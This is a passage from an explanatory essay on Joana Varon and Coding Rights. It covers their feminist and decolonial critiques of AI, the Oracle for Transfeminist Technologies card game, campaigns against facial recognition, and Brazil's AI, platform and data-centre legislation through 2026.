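Human rights law can stop a system as well as repair it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Alston had submitted a brief in the case. Some feminist critics also put rights first. *Ensamblajes algorítmicos del poder* places human rights at the core of AI governance and bases its idea of harm on an ethics of care. A similar Bot Populi essay, *artificial intelligence and the feminist decolonial imagination*, credits UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics with attention to gender, cultural diversity and the environment. But it warns that putting any such framework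 into practice means confronting the concentration of power.

Varon has since stated her position more moderately. Writing with Egaña Rojas, she called audits, bias mapping and the production of new datasets "very important and needed", but described them as strategies of resistance within an oppressive system. On this view, governments and activists should use them while also working on alternatives.

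### A card game and a garden

The first of these alternatives came out of a workshop on feminist algorithms in Rio in November 2017, held alongside a symposium on AI and inclusion. Varon told the magazine DING that "inclusion" can mean joining something that other people developed from their own perspective. Participants wrote values on sticky notes, which became the basis of the Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies, a tarot-inspired card game. Varon led the project with the designer Clara Juliano and Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Design Justice Network.

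In the card game described in Coding Rights' *The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies*, one card reminds players of who they are, which the deck ties to their bodies and territories. Players also receive an object, such as bread, lipstick or bacteria; two values, such as consent, agency or pleasure; and a situation. They must turn the object into a future technology that embodies both values and addresses the situation, without worrying about what is possible. Coding Rights' *Transfeminist Technologies* traces the situations to the Feminist Principles of the Internet, a collectively written set of goals. Joker cards prompt players to ask whether the invention should exist at all, which is much the same question Varon and Peña ask about government AI.

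In *The Future Is TransFeminist*, Varon (2020) describes one result, a "knowledge lipstick" for people organising under authoritarian rule. It would use nanobiotechnology to pass selected information to another person through a consensual kiss, so there would be no central channel to monitor. Another group, at an event on cooperatives hosted by Brazil's labour ministry, invented "decolonial sandals". These would connect the wearer with the history of the land underfoot, in this case a quilombo, a community founded by people who had escaped slavery. They would also give buyers information about the cooperative that made them, though a printed label could already do a modest version of this.

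Varon noticed that players in Latin America proposed drums, plants and other low-tech objects more often than players in the United States and Europe. She and Egaña Rojas developed that idea in their 2024 manifesto, which questions the term "artificial intelligence". They use the literary scholar John Rieder's argument that science fiction took shape alongside colonial expansion and repeated its fantasies, such as the explorer who treats inhabited land as empty. In their view, calling machines intelligent requires treating something else as unintelligent, and people have treated ancestral knowledge and living systems that way.

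Varon and Egaña Rojas define technology broadly. They asked 25 women and trans people from Latin America which technologies they had inherited from mothers, grandmothers and other relatives. The list includes fermentation, sewing, home remedies, watching the moon, prayer and chess. The researchers say these practices have low environmental impact, although the list also includes driving cars. This definition gives credit to people whom engineers rarely consult, but it excludes so little that it doesn't help in choosing between one tool and another.

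Their prototype is a "rustic wild garden", planned for Silo, a rural centre for art, science and farming in south-eastern Brazil. It would have compost, fungi, water storage, solar panels and a small laboratory with microscopes and sensors. Local people would first discuss whether they needed a garden. Silo's director, Cinthia Mendonça, told the researchers that she had once shown garden sensors to her farmer parents, who found them expensive and "absolutely useless". She thought sensors could teach city people to read a landscape but could not solve problems.

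The game and the garden both let people without technical training say what they want from a technology, and whether they want it. But neither would help a ministry that has no risk model choose which families to visit first. The Oracle's finished deck also has its values printed on the cards, so it is better suited to developing feminist ideas than to testing them on people who disagree. CODA-MaDICS's *Reenchantment Technologies* (2026) describes a June 2026 webinar in which Varon returned to ancestral technologies.

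### How much is new, and is it colonialism?

Varon and Peña take much of their theory from other scholars, whom they credit. They borrow the idea of data colonialism and the comparison between terms of service and colonial contracts from Couldry and Mejias. Couldry and Mejias write mainly about corporations and everyone whose life they track, while Varon and Peña give more attention to the state and to inequality within a country. They describe local elites classifying the data of the poor while foreign companies profit from selling the tools.

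Paola Ricaurte, an Ecuadorian scholar, criticises three assumptions behind big data: that data reflects reality, that analysing it produces the most valuable knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. Varon and Peña apply her criticism to particular government programmes and their consent forms. Varon and Egaña Rojas extend it by asking which kinds of knowledge count as technology.

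In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac distinguish algorithmic oppression, in which one group unjustly subordinates another, from exploitation of already marginalised people and from dispossession, in which power becomes concentrated in a few hands. Mohamed and Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind, and the paper offers AI researchers decolonial theory as a way to foresee harm and change their practice. Varon and Peña use these distinctions but write more for the communities that governments classify, and they are readier to conclude that a system should not be built.

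This use of "colonial" faces a serious objection. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in 2012 that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and life, and that using the word as a metaphor for other reforms makes it easier to avoid that demand. Colonial powers also conquered, enslaved and killed people on a vast scale, and recording someone's clicks is not comparable. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the economic function of colonialism and data collection, not the violence. But if the comparison rests on economic function, it is harder to say what "data colonialism" explains that "capitalism" does not.

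Varon's work answers this objection best when it concerns land. She quotes the Indigenous leader Alessandra Munduruku, who said her people did not want the internet if it meant destroying their territory. Varon and Egaña Rojas also write that miners have illegally taken gold from Indigenous lands in the Amazon, and that refiners supplying Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have traded it. The welfare cases answer the objection less well. Colombia chose a Colombian company for the SISBÉN contract as part of a plan to build a domestic data industry, although experts from MIT provided training. This supports the charge that the state experimented with poor people's data, but not the charge that a foreign power took it.

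### Who has used the work?

Other researchers have used the oppressive AI framework mainly as a source of questions. Derechos Digitales has drawn on it in research on AI in Latin American governments. Hagerty and colleagues discussed Varon and Peña's reading of Salta and added their own evidence. Varon and Egaña Rojas treated their diagram of what the term "AI" leaves out as an extension of the framework. The Oracle has reached a different audience. Berlin's Haus der Kulturen der Welt showed it as an installation, and NYCDH, a digital humanities network in New York, offered a session on redesigning everyday objects. A CUNY Graduate Center blog published a participant's account of a workshop that used the deck.

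An effect on policy is much harder to find. A change of government and an expired agreement appear to explain what happened to the Salta tool and the Brazilian trial, respectively. The Oracle did reach officials, since staff from nine Brazilian ministries took part in the event that produced the decolonial sandals. Varon told DING she hoped the workshop would help bring the game into policy-making, but she mentioned no resulting policy.

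## What does Varon want from AI law, and how does she see the large AI companies?

### Facial recognition

Coding Rights' most specific legal demand is that legislators ban facial recognition in public spaces. *Reconhecimento facial no setor público e identidades trans* (2021), by Mariah Silva and Varon, examines another use of the technology, the identity checks people must pass to get a public service, and how these checks affect trans people. Coding Rights (2022) summarised the paper's conclusions for the Senate. Major Brazilian public bodies already used facial recognition to confirm identity, but they disclosed little about how often it made mistakes or how they shared the data with each other and with companies.

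An identity check compares a new photo with the one on file and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. It can accept an impostor or reject the right person. Trans people whose looks have changed since the photo on file may be wrongly rejected more often, and a single error rate for all users would hide this. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of users and one user in 100 is trans, it could be rejecting 30% of trans users and only 0.7% of everyone else. Silva and Varon's conclusion therefore supports requiring agencies to publish error rates by group, which is a milder demand than a ban.

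Errors matter most when people have no other way to get what they need. In Venezuela, where the state used biometric checks to control purchases of basic goods, foreigners and trans people complained of discrimination, according to research that Coding Rights cited.

The call for a ban came from #SaiDaMinhaCara ("Get out of my face"), a campaign that Coding Rights ran with the consumer institute IDEC, the security research centre CESeC, and MediaLab at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. From 21 June 2022, more than 50 legislators from different parties filed state and municipal bills in 12 states and the Federal District to ban facial recognition in public spaces.

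The organisations' joint text described several false matches. On the second day of a trial of the system in Rio de Janeiro, police detained a woman whom it had confused with someone already in prison. A man in Piauí spent three days in jail because of another error. The text gave no count of correct matches, and better software could reduce the mistakes. But the organisations also argued that checking every face treats everyone who walks past as a suspect, however accurate the system is. They objected to the cost as well, since Bahia planned to spend R$665 million extending its system to more than 70 towns, some of which lacked schools and hospitals.

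Supporters of facial recognition cite security. In September 2026 the council of Taboão da Serra, near São Paulo, unanimously approved its use in the city's schools. The bill's sponsor, Carlinhos do Leme, said it would ensure that only authorised pupils and staff got in, according to Jornal na Net's *Câmara Municipal aprova projeto para implantação de reconhecimento facial nas escolas* (2026). The security argument is easier to make for schools than for street cameras, because a school has a list of the people it expects.

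A federal bill, PL 1828/2023, would also allow facial recognition in stations, train carriages, streets and public buildings, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026), which describes the version before the Chamber of Deputies in July 2026. That version required transparency and data security and prohibited mass surveillance. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or an authority, a time limit and an auditable record. These are useful limits on a search for one person, but the software has to scan every face in a street to find one, so the ban on mass surveillance would mean little without a strict definition.

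The bill had also been on the Chamber's agenda for 17 June. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, asked deputies to withdraw it and warned that it would turn Brazil into a state of facial surveillance, in a notice listed on its page *Vanessa Nobre*. The Chamber still sent the bill to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September 2026 and had not yet referred it to a committee, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026).

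### Brazil's AI bills

Coding Rights joined the debate on a general AI law in 2022, when a Senate commission of jurists was drafting a text to replace three earlier bills. One of them, PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had passed in 2021, set out broad principles and left most oversight to existing regulators. Coding Rights spoke at a Senate hearing in May and sent a written submission in June, signed by Varon, Peña, Vanessa Koetz and Bianca Kremer.

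The four authors wanted the law to start with the question of whether a system is necessary, as Varon and Peña had argued before. They offered the oppressive AI framework as a guide, now with eight categories because they had separated environmental damage from digital colonialism. They also had new evidence on how widely the government used AI. Coding Rights had sent freedom of information requests to 45 federal bodies, and by October 2021, 23 had answered that they used it. Little or nothing was known about whether these bodies had assessed the risks of their systems or the need for them.

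In the submission, Coding Rights argued that until someone proves a system harmless, it is very probably causing harm, especially if it targets marginalised communities. This does not follow, because a lack of assessments is not evidence of harm. The argument is easier to defend as a rule about who must produce the evidence. Coding Rights had some support for such a rule from a British study by Clayton and colleagues (2020), which it cited as showing that predictive models work poorly in children's social care. But it proposed no wording for the law and did not say who would judge whether a system was necessary.

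The jurists' draft became PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, prohibits some uses and requires impact assessments for high-risk systems. It also gives people the right to an explanation and the right to challenge decisions. The assessments partly address Coding Rights' complaint that public bodies adopt AI without studying the consequences. But many other groups had asked for assessments, and the EU was writing similar rules, so Coding Rights' submission may have made no difference. The bill mostly regulates how organisations use risky systems, while Coding Rights wanted organisations to show first that they needed the systems.

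The Senate did not adopt the ban on facial recognition that #SaiDaMinhaCara had sought. Its text restricts real-time identification in public places, with exceptions that include finding missing people and carrying out arrest warrants. In the Chamber, the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, wanted looser rules. In December 2025, member organisations of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the coalition Coding Rights had worked with on the data protection law, opposed him and called his approach unconstitutional, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025). This was the coalition's position, not a personal statement by Varon.

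The bill then stalled. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said it could not advance without prior talks with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Congress later put off the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 others attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). Congress also had a separate proposal, PL 846/2026, on AI governance in the public sector, the area that notmy.ai covers.

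### The "Fake News Bill"

Varon partly blames the large technology companies for Congress's failure to regulate them. The "Fake News Bill", PL 2630/2020, would have given platforms new duties over the content they host and promote. The Senate passed it in 2020, but the Chamber abandoned a planned vote in May 2023. Varon wrote in "Bilhões de motivos" ("Billions of reasons"), her essay in *Democracia sob pressão* (Dip, Varon and colleagues, 2025), that the companies had fought regulation with intense lobbying and "even illegal strategies", with help from the far right in Congress. She cited press reports on Google's campaign against the bill and on prosecutors who asked whether its search engine favoured pages opposing the bill. Google denied that it did. The reports show that Google campaigned forcefully, but the prosecutors' questions do not establish that the campaign was illegal.

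Congress has since turned to competition law. A bill still under negotiation in November 2026 would give the competition authority, Cade, more power over large platforms and put new obligations on companies of "systemic relevance". Vilanova (2026), in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*, reports that Motta expected the vote to slip to the following week. The bill addresses the companies' market power, which Varon had already raised at the UN, but not how they moderate content.

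### Global rules and an AI commons

In February 2023, governments and civil society groups met in Mexico City to discuss the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology then in preparation. Varon spoke there with Valeria Betancourt of APC, and their joint text is Varon and Betancourt (2023), *Coding Rights and APC intervention at the GDC Americas Multistakeholder Consultation*. The United Nations' *GDC submission Consultations Americas* lists them as separate speakers, and the first half of the text is evidently Varon's, since its speaker comes "from Brazil".

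The session was about digital inclusion, and Varon questioned that aim. When the UN first took up internet policy, the main problem was that many people weren't connected. Now, she argued, each new user gives a few companies more data and more market power, so inclusion is "more likely to mean becoming a target of surveillance capitalism". Betancourt gave more weight to what people could gain from technology if they had the skills to use it and helped design it.

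Varon asked for international action to break up monopolies, regulate platforms and limit or prohibit surveillance tools. She also wanted collective rights, such as "data unions", which would presumably bargain over data as trade unions bargain over pay. A data union is more practical than asking a neighbourhood to consent as a body, because people could join or leave. But it would work better against a company that needs users than against a ministry that can withhold a benefit. States recognised concentrated market power as a problem in the compact they adopted in 2024, but they did not commit to breaking up any company.

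Varon and her colleagues also object to who gets heard in these debates. Coding Rights published an open letter in which digital justice and human rights experts from several countries addressed journalists and policymakers. The letter was about technology experts from the "Global Majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and their diasporas. Its headline criticised a "White-Male-Dominated AI Debate".

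Coding Rights' main alternative to the large companies is a "federated AI commons", which it proposed in a policy brief for the G20 group of major economies. A commons is a resource that its users govern together, and a federation links separate groups without putting one of them in charge. The proposal therefore seems to call for many independently run AI projects. They would have to share data, infrastructure and computing power, which Coding Rights says a few companies in the Global North now control. This arrangement could suit small models for a particular language or public service. Training the most capable models this way would be much harder, because it takes huge numbers of chips working together and someone has to pay for them.

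### "Billions of reasons"

Varon set out her view of the companies most fully in the 2025 essay. She begins by noting that the world's five richest people at the time were all founders of US technology companies. A chart compares their fortunes with the gross domestic product of countries such as Chile and Hungary. The comparison is loose, because GDP measures a year's production rather than accumulated wealth, but it conveys the scale. Varon argues that in a capitalist system, concentrated wealth amounts to concentrated power.

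In Varon's account, the companies long presented themselves as socially minded and open to light regulation. They continued to do so through Edward Snowden's revelations about surveillance in 2013, the Cambridge Analytica scandal and later complaints by their own staff. Governments responded with data protection laws, including Brazil's. She now writes that these laws, of a kind Coding Rights had campaigned for, rested on a vague notion of consent and gave the companies a "safe harbour" for their existing practices.

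Varon thinks the relationship between the large AI companies and the US government changed with Donald Trump's second term. The heads of Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and OpenAI attended his inauguration alongside Elon Musk, who then led a government agency for several months. She argues that these men had gone from lobbying the government to joining it or trading favours with it. She adds that this did not necessarily make them Republicans or supporters of the far right, and asks what ideology made the alliance possible.

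Varon draws on the first episode of IMAGINE, Coding Rights' podcast, with the philosopher Annette Zimmermann and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. She defines longtermism as the view that our main moral concern should be humanity's long-term future. In her reading, this means that only threats to the survival of the species matter, not present human rights problems. She describes effective accelerationism, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022, as a belief in unrestricted technological progress, led by AI, regardless of the consequences.

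The harsher claims in the essay come from her guests. Zimmermann said that accelerationism accepts "massive" injustice and has explicit ties to far-right thought. As evidence, she said that the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* quotes an Italian fascist manifesto. Andreessen in fact paraphrased Filippo Marinetti's *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, which predates fascism, though Marinetti later became a fascist. Gebru traced the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to eugenics, an argument she had made with Émile Torres in 2024. Gebru and Torres group longtermism, effective altruism, transhumanism and four related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. Varon agrees that these ideologies overlap, and she herself writes that a notion of accelerated efficiency "with eugenicist bases" unites the technology billionaires.

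Longtermists would reject this description. The philosopher William MacAskill calls the long-term future "a key moral priority", which leaves room for others, and many effective altruists give money to fight malaria and poverty. Varon's reading is closer to the "strong longtermism" that MacAskill defended with Hilary Greaves, the view that the best choice in today's most important decisions depends mostly on effects on the far future. Longtermists and accelerationists also want different laws. Many longtermists support strict rules for AI because they fear it could destroy humanity, whereas Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes and argues that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. By grouping them together, Varon obscures a dispute that bears directly on the regulation she wants.

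She also quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that freedom and democracy were no longer compatible and named women's right to vote as an obstacle to libertarian politics. Thiel later added that he did not want to take the vote away from anyone. Varon writes that Mark Zuckerberg explicitly criticised Brazil's Supreme Court when he announced Meta's looser moderation rules in January 2025, but he spoke of "secret courts" in Latin America without naming any. He defended the new rules as a way to reduce censorship and mistaken removals. Coding Rights warned that they would worsen attacks on women, Black and Indigenous people, and LGBTQIA+ people.

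Varon's economic explanation is more convincing than the ideological one. She writes that with the far right in power in Washington, companies could drop their "good guy" masks and cut spending on safety, diversity and policy staff in the Global South. Six technology companies still spent US$17.5 million on lobbying in the United States in the first quarter of 2025. An executive who cares only about profit would make the same choices, whatever they believed about eugenics or the far future. The economic explanation also fits the limits of the companies' alliance with Trump, which Varon acknowledges. His tariffs hurt the companies, and Musk soon fell out with him.

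Varon does not say in the essay whether superintelligence is possible or when it might arrive. She defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities, and contrasts it with existing systems "specialised" in certain functions, such as chatbots. That description was already a poor fit for chatbots in 2025, when a single model could translate, write software and answer legal questions. She mentions that Google and Meta taught members of Brazil's Liberal Party, former president Jair Bolsonaro's party, to use their generative AI tools. She has used such tools herself, and the essay credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with helping to make its diagram of billionaires and their ideologies.

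### Data centres

Coding Rights has also studied the buildings, minerals and land that AI depends on. It belongs to a feminist coalition from Chile, Brazil and Mexico that produced TRAMAS, a set of four case studies on how the technology industry affects communities. The Brazilian study looks at digital farming in Matopiba, an agricultural frontier in the country's north and north-east.

In September 2025 Coding Rights and the Instituto Latinoamericano de Terraformación responded to a Brazilian government consultation on data centres. A provisional measure, MP 1318/2025, offered tax breaks to attract them, and the government promised innovation, jobs and economic returns. The two organisations said most of the jobs would end with construction, as in Querétaro in Mexico, because a finished data centre needs few staff. They also warned that heavy use of water and electricity could be "catastrophic"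 for nearby communities, since Brazil already has blackouts and water shortages.

The government did attach conditions to the tax breaks. Companies had to reserve 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market, invest in local research, and use clean energy and at most 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that limit, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power would use about 120,000 litres of water a day, roughly what 800 people use at home. If enforced, the limit weakens the objection about cooling water, though the data centre would still draw 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day from the grid.

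The two sides also mean different things by sovereignty. The government argued that Brazil sends too much of its data abroad and should process it at home. Coding Rights replied that foreign companies with a record of surveillance would still control the data. This is a good point, because US law can require American companies to hand over data they store in other countries. Coding Rights would rather build national capacity through public universities, free software and technical training, and it wants federal environmental categories for data centres. National ownership would address the concern about control, but a Brazilian-owned data centre of the same size would need just as much power.

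In February 2026, after the consultation, the deputy José Guimarães introduced PL 278/2026 to continue the tax incentives through an ordinary law. Data Privacy Brasil argued that companies receiving them should have to publish their environmental impacts.

### AI in the 2026 elections

Varon was more hopeful about what activists could do with AI in Brazil's 2026 elections. She said in Coding Rights' *Lampejo* (2026) that AI "amplifies disinformation and gender-based political violence" but "also opens up opportunities". Lampejo ("flash of light") is a programme of free workshops that Coding Rights ran with three other groups. It planned to reach 1,400 people, including candidates, journalists and members of social movements, in 11 cities between June and October. The workshops covered disinformation, digital security, help for people under attack and feminist uses of technology. A partner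 group, MariaLab, ran a support line for digital emergencies.

Evidence supported her concern about disinformation. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an observatory run by Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab recorded 137 cases of AI-generated political content, about two-thirds of them unlabelled. Politicians and other political actors had posted a third of the items. Brazil's electoral court had already responded in March by introducing labelling rules and banning new synthetic content from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.
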